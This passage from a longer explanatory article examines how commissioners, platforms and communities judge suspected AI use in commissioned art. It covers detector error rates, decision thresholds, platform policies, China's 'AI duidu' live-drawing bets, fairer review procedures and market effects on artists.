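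Agreement was still useful. Requiring two flags instead of one cut false alarms from 20.7% to 1.7%, although it also cut the share of AI images caught from 96% to 69%. Agreement is less useful when the detectors have more in common. The system in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) produces five scores, but three come from versions of the same detector and can all fail on the same file. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) left a second text detector out of its estimates partly because it came from the same developer as the first.

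Detectors also tend to miss the same images. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online. For 37% of the images, at least 18 of the systems answered "real". A commissioner who gets three clean results may therefore have used three detectors that share the same weakness.

A commissioner's suspicion and a detector's score can also have the same cause. If an artist paints very smooth skin, the smoothness may both make the commissioner suspicious and raise the score. Her judgment is even less independent if she sees the score first. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), people compared a robber's face with three others, each shown with a computer's confidence score. The researchers had assigned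 the scores at random, yet participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar, at 4.2 out of 7 against 3.2 for the lowest. The scores didn't affect which face they finally picked as the robber.

In Thompson's model of fingerprint examination, if such a nudge leads an examiner to require slightly less similarity before declaring a match, the likelihood ratio of that match can fall from about 500 to 39. Anyone who then combines the match with the information that influenced the examiner counts that information twice.

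Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, recommends examining the item itself before seeing anything else about the case. For a commission, this means finishing a visual inspection before running a detector. A friend who gives a second opinion shouldn't know the detector's score or what the commissioner suspects.

### How sure to be before acting

Even a correct probability doesn't settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let *p* be the chance that the picture is AI-made, *F* the harm of acting against an honest artist, and *M* the harm of letting a dishonest one off. Acting has an expected cost of *(1 − p)F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. The two are equal at

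*p = F / (F + M)*

and acting is better only above that point. Medicine uses the same reasoning to decide when to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis, as *The threshold model revisited* explains. Doctors may treat suspected malaria when it is not very probable, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*.

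If wrongly accusing an artist is as bad as missing AI use, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability that the artist used AI. The legal saying that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. A commissioner who counts only the harm to herself will set the threshold far too low, because the artist suffers most of the harm from a false accusation.

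### From accepting the picture to accusing the artist

A more severe response requires stronger evidence. The costs below are rough guesses for a £300 commission with a final payment of £100.

| Response | Harm if the artist is honest | Harm of holding back if she isn't | Act only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for process evidence | £10 (a few minutes and some irritation) | £100 | 9% |
| Withhold the final payment | £200 (the payment and a dispute) | £100 | 67% |
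| Seek a full refund | £1,200 (the fee, the lost work and perhaps her standing on a platform) | £300 | 80% |
| Accuse her publicly | £30,000 (perhaps a year's income) | £300 | 99% |

The commissioner should accept the picture if the probability that it was made with AI is below 9%. The assumed base rate of 10% is already above that, which is a good reason to ask for sketches and look at the layers in every commission. Artists are also less likely to take offence at a request that everyone gets.

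The next two steps also depend on the contract. If it makes the final payment conditional on agreed records, as the terms for the £600 lighthouse cover do, and those records are missing, the commissioner doesn't need to estimate the chance that AI was used. If the contract gives her no right to withhold payment, a high probability of AI use doesn't give her that right.

If the CLIP detector's published error rates are right, a flagged piece has a 97% chance of having been made with AI, which is still below the threshold for a public accusation. If the detector's false-alarm rate is really 5%, the chance is only 56%, which doesn't justify withholding payment either.

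A serious objection to relying on this arithmetic is that some honest artists would lose money largely because other people cheat. At a base rate of 40%, the arithmetic would justify withholding payment after a single flag from the ResNet-18 detector, which flags one honest artist in 12. Thompson discusses the legal scholar E.K. Cheng's view that courts should first keep the risk to innocent people low, whatever the overall balance of harms. The same principle makes sense here, so a commissioner should have evidence about the particular picture, such as an admission or an AI company's watermark in the original file, before demanding a refund or going public. Even a watermark check may give false alarms. Ali found none when running OpenAI's check on 200 real photographs, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.8%.

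### A fox in a library

Suppose a commissioner pays £200 of a £300 fee for a picture of a fox librarian, with the last £100 due 14 days after delivery. The agreement forbids generated imagery and lets her see the layered file on a video call. She notices that two bookshelves end in mid-air and suspects that AI made them. She then runs a detector, which flags the picture.

If the detector is about as good as the ResNet-18 one, its flag raises the chance that the art was made with AI from 10% to 36%. Counting her suspicion as a separate clue would raise it to 48%. But the same shelves may have caused both the flag and her suspicion, so the chance is probably between 36% and 48%. That is enough to ask for process evidence but not to withhold payment.

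On the call, the artist hides the fox's layers one by one until only a rough sketch is left, which matches one she sent three weeks earlier. The shelves, however, are all on one layer. She says she merged them to keep the file small, and opens a copy saved four days before delivery in which half the shelves are still plain brown blocks.

The remaining question is whether the artist painted the shelves, so the fox's layers help little. No study has measured how often honest and dishonest artists have files like these, so the commissioner has to guess. She thinks a merged background is twice as likely if the shelves are AI-made, and the half-finished copy is six times as likely if the artist painted them. Multiplying the earlier odds by 2 and dividing by 6 gives a 16% to 24% chance that the shelves are AI-made. If the copy were only twice as likely when the artist painted them, that chance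 would still be no higher than 48%.

She considers trying a second detector, but *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that a test is useful only if its result could change what happens next. A second flag as strong as the first, even if fully independent, would raise her estimate to 61% at most, below the 67% she would need to withhold payment. She skips the second detector, asks the artist to finish the two shelves as an ordinary correction, and pays the last £100.

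## Handling an accusation: platform reviews, live drawing tests and refunds

Many doubts about a commission can be settled as in the fox librarian case, with a question, a look at the working file and a small correction. But suppose another commissioner pays £240 for a picture of her character, a beekeeper in a walled garden, and the agreement forbids generated imagery. The picture arrives on time, but the wings of several bees merge into the hive behind them, and a detector flags the file. When she asks about the wings, the artist replies only, "I don't use AI."

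The commissioner can ask again privately, report the artist to the platform, seek a refund or accuse the artist in public. In one Chinese commission community, she could also challenge the artist to an AI duidu, a bet in which the accused artist draws live and the community votes on whether the artist used AI for the disputed picture.

### Asking again in private

The second message should point to the place in the picture, name the records the agreement lets her see, and give the artist reasonable time to find them. She might write, "The wings on the left-hand hive still look wrong to me. Could you show me that layer on a call in the next week?" She shouldn't ask for proof that the artist never uses AI, since nobody can prove that. If she mentions the detector, she should name it and include its scores for the artist's older paintings.

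The artist should answer the question about the wings with evidence the commissioner can check, not just a flat denial. A sketch of the bees or a saved copy with a half-finished hive may settle the matter in minutes. If she used generative fill on the hive, she should say so and offer whatever remedy the agreement provides.

The tone of an artist's reply affects these disputes more than it should. Shen and colleagues found that defiant replies often turned a suspicion into a public fight, and one accuser proposed a bet because the artist had answered in an "unfriendly tone". But rudeness is poor evidence of AI use, because an honest artist has good reason to be angry about a false accusation.

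If the artist stops replying, the steps in VGen's *Can I get a refund* would make sense on most platforms. The client rereads the artist's terms, messages the artist on VGen and any other channel the two have used, and checks the artist's social media for announcements. If she hears nothing for seven to ten days, she sends support her order number, screenshots of her messages and a short account of the problem.

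The commissioner also has to watch the payment deadlines. Under CREPE's (2026) terms, which took effect on 15 June, a commission counts as complete if she doesn't respond within five days of delivery. On VGen, she loses her refund protection when she approves releasing the money, or when the platform releases it because she ignored the artist's request. She should put her doubt in writing before either happens, even if the conversation then takes another fortnight.

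### How platforms handle a report

VGen asks users who suspect AI to report the artist and not to harass her. Its staff investigate, but they act only if they are "100% certain". If they applied that standard literally, hardly any evidence could meet it except an admission or perhaps an AI company's mark in the original file. In practice, staff probably drop most doubtful cases. This fits VGen's view of false alarms, but the beekeeper's owner could report a real cheat and see nothing happen. VGen's guidance gives no deadline for the artist's reply and no appeal procedure.

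CREPE's procedure is much more detailed. The company bans generated finished art and generated drafts that an artist traces or retouches, with narrow exceptions for uses the client agreed to beforehand. When staff suspect AI, they may scan the metadata, run detectors, inspect the picture and consider reports from others. They can ask the artist for working files, a recording of the whole process, a description of her tools and method, or anything else they reasonably need. She has seven days to respond. If she sends nothing and has no good excuse, CREPE may treat the picture as AI-made. She can object to a decision within 14 days, and the company then has 14 days to answer.

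CREPE promises not to show the artist's files to anyone else, including the client, except to check the facts, and to delete them promptly afterwards. The artist should keep her own copies, because she would have to send everything again if she were accused a second time.

The standard of proof is less reassuring, because the terms treat any decision that CREPE makes in good faith and on reasonable suspicion as legitimate. They also rule out liability for wrong decisions unless the company acted deliberately or with gross negligence. CREPE can stop the commission and freeze the artist's sales and withdrawals before it reaches a decision. It states that the freeze is not a finding of fault, but the freeze may still leave an artist short of money for rent. An artist who objects to the decision has to object to CREPE itself, and if both sides use all the time allowed, she could wait 35 days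 for a final answer, plus however long CREPE takes over its first decision.

CREPE may also treat a picture as AI-made if the artist faked a time-lapse or deleted metadata to mislead a reviewer. Many artists strip metadata from their exports for privacy, so they should keep an untouched original to explain the missing metadata.

CREPE also protects accused artists from other users. Its *Behavioral Misconduct* penalises insults, threats and defamation, among other acts. A client who insults an artist could therefore face a penalty even if her accusation about the picture is correct.

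On Mihuashi, the platform is sometimes the first to suspect an artist of using AI. Shen and colleagues report that it identified one artist's pictures as AI-generated, and the artist protested publicly. One interviewee said that platform reviews usually look at the finished picture and a few process images. Others had seen suspected AI work among certified artists and in featured rankings. People who have seen both disputed accusations and suspected AI work that the platform endorsed may stop trusting its judgment in either case.

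ArtStation is mainly a portfolio site, but clients and studios also look for artists there. In September 2026, under its new owner KitBash, it began marking all work "NoAI" by default, which signals that AI companies may not train on it. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that the change didn't ban AI art, and that ArtStation admitted its existing labels and filters hadn't kept generated pictures from overwhelming the site.

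Since a second change in November, artists must declare whether a piece is mainly AI-generated, mixed or made without generative AI, and users can report work they think is mislabelled, according to Creative Bloq's *Is ArtStation's new AI art policy good enough?*. Those reports feed a filter. Its "Strict" setting hides a picture from the user after just a few reports, while "Loose" hides only pictures with the strongest signals. Nobody checks whether a report is true before the filter acts, so a few mistaken or hostile people could hide an honest artist's work from the users who care most about human-made art. Such abuse is plausible, because members of the Chinese community have used mass reporting to get artists' platform certifications removed.

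Using AI doesn't in itself break the rules on Fiverr, a large general marketplace. A client's complaint has to be that the artist ignored a timely request not to use it.

| Platform | Rule on generative AI | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| VGen | Bans it | Evidence that makes staff "100% certain" |
| CREPE | Bans it, with narrow exceptions | Reasonable suspicion, or the artist's failure to send evidence |
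| Mihuashi | Marks pictures it identifies as AI-generated | Automatic tagging and staff reviews |
| ArtStation | Allows it if the artist declares it | The artist's declaration and the number of user reports |
| Fiverr | Allows it unless the client asked for none | The client's instructions |

### Getting the money back

A platform that bans AI doesn't necessarily refund the client. VGen's refund protection covers late work, for 150 days on PayPal payments and 75 days on payments through VGen's own system. It doesn't cover money sent outside the site. The beekeeper commission arrived on time, so the commissioner would have to rely on the artist's refund terms and any agreement they had made about AI.

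CREPE makes the artist responsible for refunding a client who bought a picture that broke the AI ban. In clear cases, CREPE may pay the client out of the artist's earnings. But it also warns that it has no obligation to intervene in disputes between members, so a client can't count on that payment. Artconomy, another commission platform, holds the payment until the work is complete and accepts disputes about problems with the picture as well as delays, according to its *When Things go Wrong*.

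The commissioner could also ask her bank for a chargeback, which reverses a card payment, but this is risky if her evidence is weak. According to VGen's *What happens if a client issues a chargeback*, the company investigates with the client's bank. If it concludes that she simply regrets the purchase, it asks her to withdraw the claim, and if she refuses, it suspends her account and bans her card. The page doesn't mention suspected AI use, so a client who has only a detector score and some odd wings can't be sure how staff would classify her claim. If she paid through PayPal, VGen leaves the artist to argue the case with PayPal.

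A chargeback makes most sense when the artist has admitted using AI or broken a clear term and still refuses to give a refund. The commissioner should give both the artist and the platform a chance to refund her before filing one.

If VGen suspends an artist, the client may still get a refund, because suspended artists can still message existing clients, deliver work and return money. VGen's *Suspended or Restricted Accounts* adds that an artist's page may look blank because she can't take new orders, and that nine times out of ten this is because she has three or more overdue commissions. A blank page therefore doesn't necessarily mean that VGen has caught the artist using AI.

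### How an AI duidu works

The Chinese community that Shen and colleagues studied has no platform it trusts to settle these disputes, so its members built a procedure of their own. The researchers recruited 17 people through Xiaohongshu, the social media platform where many of the bets take place. Eleven had been accusers, five had been intermediaries and three were accused artists. (Two people had been both accusers and intermediaries.)

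Disputes that lead to a bet usually start with an accusation from a stranger. Five of the accusers first saw the disputed picture because an algorithm recommended it, so the accuser often hasn't paid for anything. Most people who suspect an artist keep quiet, partly because they fear the artist's fans, but once somebody posts a complaint, others join in. The argument then spreads through comments and private messages until one side proposes a bet. Accused artists proposed bets surprisingly often, and one told critics to stop accusing and sign a betting contract.

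The two sides next agree on the terms. Templates for written agreements exist, but five interviewees described bets made without a written agreement. Each side usually stakes two to three times the artist's commission price, which would be £480 to £720 for the £240 beekeeper commission. Some people bet sums unrelated to the price, and others bet only a public apology. Artists sometimes proposed high stakes to scare off challengers, while accusers lowered the stakes to get an artist to accept.

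An intermediary from the community holds the money, watches the stream, saves evidence, moderates the chat, prepares the ballot, checks who may vote and announces the result. People choose intermediaries for their reputation, experience and apparent neutrality, though some people hardly check.

Then the artist draws live. The accuser normally sets an assignment that resembles the disputed picture in character, angle or style, so that viewers can compare the two. In seven cases the accuser chose the subject and revealed it only after the stream began, which left the artist no time to prepare a generated picture. In others, the artist picked one image from a set the accuser had prepared. Most bets require a complete picture. Some early streams ran so long that the community settled on a norm of about two hours, partly out of concern for the artists. Audiences range from three or four people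 to several thousand.

Finally, the community votes through an online survey. Voters usually have to show that they are recognised artists or experienced commissioners, for example with a Mihuashi certification or records of their spending on commissions. They look at technique more than at whether the two pictures are alike. They check whether the artist builds up a face in the same way, chooses colours by the same logic, and spends time on the parts that are hard to draw. Some also check whether an odd mistake from the disputed picture reappears. One interviewee said an artist had copied even the errors of a generated image.

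Shen and colleagues show the results of two votes. In one, 157 of 202 voters (77.7%) decided that the artist had used AI. In the other, where each side had staked 800 yuan, 252 of 287 voters (87.8%) decided the same.

The intermediary pays the winner or makes the loser apologise, and posts the result. Losing the money usually hurts an artist less than the response from other members, who blacklist her, warn clients away and may get her certification removed. Some losers refund earlier clients, and some delete their accounts. The community can't stop anyone from starting again under a new name, and an artist whose customers have never heard of the bet may lose very little.

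### Why people started betting

Interviewees gave three reasons for turning to the AI duidu. Platforms seemed unable to recognise generated work once somebody had retouched it. Clients who felt cheated wanted somebody to acknowledge it, and some couldn't judge the work themselves. One accused artist sympathised, describing a client who happily posts her new picture, only for strangers to tell her it is AI. The client can't draw, so she needs some way to find out whether they are right.

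The third reason for live drawing tests was that people had lost trust in layer files and process videos. A live drawing of a surprise subject seemed much harder to prepare in advance.

The first bets involved no money. A group of people asked a suspected artist to draw on a livestream. According to one intermediary, members added stakes because an artist with nothing to lose might disappear, and because an artist who had been telling the truth deserved compensation. Neither side trusted the other to hold the money, so the community had to bring in intermediaries.

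The stake also gives accusers a reason to think before they post, because they can lose money too. But it compensates an honest artist poorly. If she has a 60% chance of winning an 800-yuan bet, she gains only 160 yuan on average (0.6 × 800 − 0.4 × 800) and runs a 40% risk that the community will treat her as a cheat.

### What a live drawing can show

A live drawing test is best at exposing artists who draw much worse than the disputed picture suggests. If someone sold a picture of a beautifully lit walled garden but can't draw a bee sitting on a flower, most viewers will quickly see the problem.

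A poor drawing in a live test is strong evidence only if an honest artist would be unlikely to produce one in the same conditions, and those conditions can be bad. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day at work, and early mockery from viewers ruined their concentration. In another case, the rules limited toilet breaks to five minutes. The format also kept artists from resting or consulting references as they normally would. An artist who developed a picture over two weeks may be unable to match it in two hours while an audience watches for mistakes.

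A good drawing, like a good performance on a live call, doesn't rule out AI use, because a skilled artist who used AI to save time could manage it too. One interviewee described a famous case in which the artist's earlier work matched the disputed picture and he clearly had the ability to make it. Many people still believed he had retouched an AI image, and a livestream could hardly have settled the question.

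A large majority doesn't solve this either. The 252 people who voted against one artist judged the same drawing, and some may have read the same chat, so their votes were far from independent. Shen and colleagues also cite research on online juries, in which groups reached consistent decisions partly because members reinforced the initial majority, so consistent votes can still be wrong.

Voters' qualifications are also uncertain. Interviewees said that some people who spend heavily on commissions can't recognise AI art, and that platform-certified artists aren't necessarily good at spotting it. Some bets give artists' votes more weight. In others, a well-known artist's opinion effectively decided a dispute that voting had failed to settle.

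A better way to evaluate the AI duidu would be to run it on artists whose pictures are known to have been made with or without AI, and count the wrong verdicts. Shen and colleagues interviewed people about real disputes, where nobody knew the right answer for certain, so their study can't provide an error rate.

### How the bets go wrong

The person drawing on a live stream may not be the artist who sold the picture. In one case, the accuser found that the person negotiating through the account was speaking for another artist, who lived near an art academy.

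Intermediaries have no formal qualifications or supervision. One disappeared with the money. Interviewees also described intermediaries who took bribes, received a percentage, collected evidence for the accuser or were friends planted by one side. The chat can also be moderated unfairly. Accusers and intermediaries sometimes removed hints that might have helped the artist, which is reasonable in a test, but one interviewee described muting viewers who disagreed.

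People told the researchers that the rules had also changed the day before a stream, during it and even after the result. One accused artist thought that finishing the drawing and proving it was handmade would be enough, and learned only after losing that this had never been the rule. The artist hadn't understood the procedure and had accepted whatever the others said. Newcomers are especially vulnerable because they know fewer of the community's conventions and may also be more likely to attract suspicion.

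An artist can't safely refuse a live drawing test, because many people read a refusal, or a later withdrawal, as an indirect confession. One accuser did admit that plenty of artists are just socially anxious. An accuser who won't bet also loses credibility, but other people see this as backing down from an argument, which is much less damaging than a reputation for fraud. An honest artist who fears the camera may therefore have to choose between taking a test she will probably fail and refusing it, which will count against her.

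Harassment can do more harm than the verdict. One accused artist's bet never took place, but people harassed her online so badly that she went to the police, who opened an administrative case for insult. She pointed out that people announce who won but rarely mention the psychological damage. Another interviewee warned that many community members are minors and that these disputes could push someone into a serious crisis. Accusers get abuse too, sometimes before anyone has voted.

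### The case for a deterrent

Most interviewees still thought the bets were worthwhile, mainly as a deterrent. One called the livestream "a filter" and said it could not settle a case conclusively. Another said the point was to set rules. A third argued that public scrutiny does more good than harm because it makes using AI secretly riskier.

This is a better defence than claiming that the vote finds the truth, but it depends on whom the bets deter. Someone who can barely draw has good reason to fear a challenge. A skilled artist who uses AI to finish pictures faster has much less reason, since she would probably draw well enough to win the stake. Honest artists who are slow, shy or easily flustered also face the threat of a challenge.

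Most of the people defending the practice had also used it against others. All the interviewees were women aged 18 to 32. Two of the three accused artists had lost their bets, and the third's was cancelled. Of the 20 outcomes the interviewees reported, ten were wins for the accuser, eight were cancellations and two were bets still in progress, though several interviewees may have been describing the same bet. No artist was cleared, so the study provides almost no evidence about what happens to artists who win.

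Such artists exist, though one accuser estimated that there had been only "maybe ten or twenty". Another interviewee thought accusers usually won because people rarely challenge an artist whose work has no visible problems. That may be true, but accusers would also usually win if voters assumed that most accused artists were guilty.

Participants suggested improving the bets by having a second-hand marketplace such as Xianyu hold the money and arbitrate, replacing the intermediaries with software, or having a dedicated platform certify voters. One person suggested watching the artist in person. These changes would make theft, bribery and stand-ins less likely, but they wouldn't help anyone tell whether a skilled artist had used AI on an earlier picture.

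### A fairer procedure

The art contest that disqualified Mizkai in a 2023 dispute treated her badly. It asked her for proof only after she had entered, and she couldn't know how much would be enough. She told Hackaday that having to prove herself several times was so draining that she no longer wanted to enter competitions. Hackaday argued that contests that care about proof must publish firm requirements at the start.

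A commission platform could tell artists when they sign up which records it will accept if they are accused of using AI. It might ask for two dated sketches and a look at the layered file, or earlier saved copies from artists who merge their layers. If an accused artist provided these records and they were consistent with the picture, the case would end unless new evidence appeared. If she couldn't provide them, the platform could apply the penalty its rules set for missing records. It shouldn't announce that she had used AI, because a lost file doesn't show that.

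The review should be private. In the beekeeper example, one trained reviewer who draws in a similar style could examine the files and ask the artist about the bees' wings, without the commissioner's friends or the artist's fans watching. The commissioner would receive the reasons for the decision but not the layered file. If a live drawing would help, it should be short, private and on a subject related to the disputed part. The artist should be free to refuse it and offer other evidence.

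The platform should also publish its standard of proof and say who has to meet it. Closing an artist's account should take far stronger evidence than asking for her sketches, so neither VGen's standard of certainty nor CREPE's standard of reasonable suspicion seems right for every decision. The platform should have to prove AI use, since it holds the artist's money and can end her access to clients. It could hold the payment for the disputed picture during the review, but freezing all her earnings over one £240 job is hard to justify without signs of wider fraud.

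An artist who loses should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision. If two reviewers each spend an hour on the case at £30 an hour, the review costs £60. That is a quarter of the beekeeper's price, and neither the client nor the artist is likely to pay it. A platform that takes a share of thousands of commissions can spread the cost, and could reduce it by offering the second review only when the artist points to a specific mistake or has new evidence.

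Existing procedures are worst at clearing an artist's name. Shen and colleagues found that the community put great effort into identifying and punishing suspected AI users but had few ways to restore the reputation of anyone it had wrongly accused. If the accusation stayed private, a private decision is enough. If the commissioner posted it publicly, she should correct it in the same place and ask people who shared it to do the same, and the platform should remove any AI tag or warning it added. The artist should approve the wording first, because some artists would prefer a quiet deletion to another post that links their name to AI.

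## What suspicion does to prices, working habits and careers

An unproven accusation can cost an artist money, because people tend to value a picture less once they think AI made it. Suspicion can also hurt artists whom nobody has accused, because buyers may offer less for all pictures if they can't tell handmade ones from generated ones.

### The same art with a different label

Researchers can measure the effect of belief by showing two groups the same art and telling them different things about who made it. In *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, people who thought humans had made the artworks gave them an average score of 5.12, while those who thought AI had made them gave 4.47. The groups differed clearly on how much they liked the works and how sincere and moving they found them, but only marginally on beauty. An older experiment, *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of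 AI Artwork*, found that viewers reported weaker emotions when they believed AI had made the art (3.17 against 4.09).

Commissioned pictures rarely carry a label saying whether AI made them, so clients judge for themselves. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, asked 201 adults in the UK to rate 40 pictures without telling them which 20 came from Midjourney. Participants liked the AI pictures more, rating them 59 out of 100 compared with 47 for the human ones, and couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Yet the more strongly they believed that AI had made a picture, the less they liked it, regardless of who or what had made it.

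The researchers kept generating AI pictures until the results were acceptable but chose the human works without regard to their aesthetic qualities, so the AI pictures' higher score doesn't show that people generally prefer AI art. Participants also judged for themselves which pictures were AI, so some of the lower scores for suspected AI may have come from people who disliked a picture first and suspected AI as a result.

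Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human wrote it. The gap in ratings between poems people thought were human-written and poems they thought were AI-made was about as large as the effect of telling people who the author was. A client who is disappointed for an ordinary reason, such as the wrong expression on her character's face, may therefore be quicker to suspect AI.

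The penalty doesn't appear in every study. In *Eyes can tell*, participants looked about a third of a second longer at paintings they thought were made by humans, but didn't rate them significantly differently.

### What people say they would pay

The evidence about money is weaker. Shen and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of respondents would not pay the same price for AI art as for human work. The figure comes from *Digital Disruption in Art* (Włodarczyk, 2024), which polled a YouTube community interested in economics. Of the 639 people who answered the question about price, 11% would pay the same and 10% had no opinion. The poll didn't measure how much less the others would pay, and nothing suggests that they were regular buyers of art. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but people may not actually pay what they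 say they would in a survey.

Włodarczyk predicts that human-made work will eventually sell for 300–500% more than comparable AI work. He bases this partly on goods such as handmade tables, which he found priced 250–300% above mass-produced ones. Those tables also differ in materials and design, so they are weak evidence for how buyers would price two digital pictures that look alike. A novice artist interviewed for *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024) said that clients usually pay less for AI-assisted work because it takes less time.

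All these figures concern pictures that people know or believe are AI-made. A buyer who only suspects a picture is AI-made would presumably want a smaller discount, but a well-known economic model shows how much damage even a smaller discount can do.

### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how uncertainty about quality can ruin a market. The seller knows whether a car is good or a "lemon", but the buyer doesn't and so offers what an average car is worth. As *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) explains, dealers whose cars are worth more than that eventually leave the market. The average car is then worse, and buyers offer even less.

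Suppose a buyer values a handmade portrait at £200 and an AI-made one at £20, but can't tell them apart. If she thinks a share *q* of the portraits on offer are AI-made, she will pay at most

*200(1 − q) + 20q = 200 − 180q*

An honest artist who needs £150 to cover her time can accept this price only while *q* is at most 50/180, or about 28%. If buyers' suspicion rises above that, she has to stop selling, while someone who generates portraits in a minute can continue at almost any price.

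The market can collapse from a lower starting point if artists have different costs. For example, a market might have 100 sellers, 20 of whom secretly use AI. The other 80 paint by hand and fall into four groups of 20, whose members need £120, £145, £160 and £180 per portrait respectively. Buyers know the share of portraits made with AI but not which sellers make them.

| Honest artists left | Share of AI-made portraits | Most that buyers will pay | Who leaves |
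|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | £164 | Those who need £180 |
| 60 | 25% | £155 | Those who need £160 |
| 40 | 33% | £140 | Those who need £145 |
| 20 | 50% | £110 | Those who need £120 |
| 0 | 100% | £20 | Nobody |

The honest artists who charge the most leave first, and each departure makes buyers more suspicious of those who remain. Buyers lose too, since many would have paid £200 to an artist willing to paint for £150.

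This can happen even when buyers overestimate how much art is AI-made. If only 5% of portraits are AI-made but buyers believe the share is 30%, the artist who needs £150 still has to leave the market. A widely reported scandal could therefore cost honest artists money without any increase in cheating.

The result depends heavily on how much less buyers value AI work. If they would pay £120 for an AI-made portrait instead of £20, the artist who needs £150 could stay in the market until buyers suspected that 62.5% of offers were AI-made. Many clients may be closer to the £120 figure. Only 14% of the clients whom Hwang and colleagues surveyed discouraged AI entirely, though most of those surveyed weren't buying art. The model fits best when clients want a person's work, as many private commissioners do.

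### What can keep honest artists selling

Commissioners often know something about the individual artist, unlike the buyers in Akerlof's model. Suppose an artist earns £50 above her costs on each £200 portrait and expects ten more orders from a regular client. Generating one portrait could save her up to £150 of work, but she would risk losing £500 in future earnings. Cheating would pay only if her chance of being caught were below 30%. An artist who expects no more orders from the client has much less to lose.

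Proof can also separate honest artists from cheats, if faking it costs enough. Once buyers assume that any portrait without proof is AI-made, a cheat who can fake the proof gets £200 instead of £20. The proof therefore works only if faking it costs more than £180 and producing it honestly costs no more than £50, the most an honest artist can afford. A tidy layered file fails this test because a model can now produce one in minutes. Sketches that respond to the client's choices, followed by a live look at the working file, come closer to passing. Makridis (2026) argues more generally that credible provenance becomes economically important if audiences value human-made work.

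According to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), AI tools let applicants on the platform Freelancer write more polished, better-tailored cover letters with less effort, which made the letters less useful to employers for judging them. The study suggests this could do more harm in markets with fewer credible alternatives to such letters. Polished portfolios may be becoming less useful to art commissioners in the same way.

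The market could also split instead of collapsing. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which cheap AI content leaves separate AI and human segments, with a gap in the middle of the quality range. For commissions, this might mean generated avatars for a few pounds and expensive work by artists with strong reputations, with fewer people earning a living in between.

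### What happened on a commission platform

The best market data come from a large Chinese platform where customers order pictures from freelance artists. In October 2022, hackers leaked NovelAI's anime image generator, and people in China could suddenly make anime pictures almost for free. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) uses 197,068 records from January 2022 to February 2023 to compare anime character art with wallpaper art, which the leaked model couldn't make.

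One study reports that the average price of anime character art fell by 64%, while orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%. These can't all be ordinary percentages, because 121% more orders at a 64% lower price would reduce revenue by about a fifth. If they are logarithmic estimates, they are consistent and mean that prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%.

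Most of the growth came from cheap personal orders, while commercial orders stayed fairly stable. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the orders after it. A fall in the cost of making pictures explains this pattern better than a lemons collapse, in which buyers would have lost trust and good sellers would have left.

But the data don't show how many of those established artists had started using the leaked model themselves, or whether their clients knew. The data also end about four months after the leak, before many clients had much experience of being deceived. The study is good evidence that cheap generators can lower prices quickly, but it can't show the effects of several years of suspicion since then.

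Illustrators report very different fortunes. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, Paul Ryding says his 25th year of freelancing was his busiest, and he now advertises his work as "handcrafted" and "human-made". Lisa Sheehan is also busy, but she gets offers of £350 for some covers, compared with around £450 fifteen years ago. Sasha Lsrblst is thinking about leaving after 16 years. The market may be splitting, but accounts from a handful of volunteers can't establish that.

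### A survey of 378 professional artists

The Carnegie Mellon University survey by Jiang and colleagues gives a broader picture of how artists think AI has affected their careers. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the researchers recruited 35 artists through a professional convention and trusted contacts, and 343 through social media. The social media recruits had to show evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio. Respondents were unpaid, and about three-quarters made their living mainly from art.

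Almost all respondents (99%) disliked generative AI, and 85% never used it in their work. Nine in ten said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 75% said it had made their jobs or client base less secure. Fewer (54%) said it had reduced their income, so some may have replaced the lost work or be worried about future losses. More than half felt they had less power to negotiate, and 6% felt they had more.

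About a third of respondents said their bosses or clients encouraged them to use AI, a third said they discouraged it, and a third reported neither. In written comments, the encouragement came mostly from employers, some of whom made using AI feel almost compulsory. Freelancers more often described clients who didn't want AI because of concerns about copyright, quality or reputation. One illustrator found that publishers enforced bans while advertising clients were more relaxed. Some artists who avoided AI still had to work from AI-generated pictures supplied by clients.

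Others worried about having to prove that their work wasn't made with AI. One described "pressure and anxiety in proving you are a real person", and said that people online now study art for signs of AI more than they enjoy it. Another had seen artists falsely accused and now recorded themselves making most pieces. Respondents raised these worries in optional comments, so we can't tell from the survey how common they are.

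A few artists had benefited. One illustrator and printmaker said the spread of AI art had "just brought me more customers". Another had built up a clientele partly because she didn't use AI. But only 17% felt positive about the future of their careers, and 61% felt negative.

The sample probably exaggerates both the dislike of AI and the harm from it. The researchers presented the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which would attract people with strong views. It also spread through the social network of the first author, who is an illustrator. Most respondents lived in the United States, Canada or Europe. Envato's survey, in which most creative workers used AI, reached a very different group. The Carnegie Mellon results are best read as the experience of several hundred committed artists, many of whom sell the kind of work that commissioners want to be sure is human-made.

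### Changes in working habits

Artists mention keeping records more than any other habit. The people Shen and colleagues interviewed also described archives of sketches, project files and recordings. Keeping these records takes time and reduces artists' privacy. Earlier research they cite found that streaming their work can make artists feel vulnerable, and that many don't want to stream the whole process. An artist who works under a pseudonym in a shared bedroom gives up more privacy by filming her desk than one with a private studio does.

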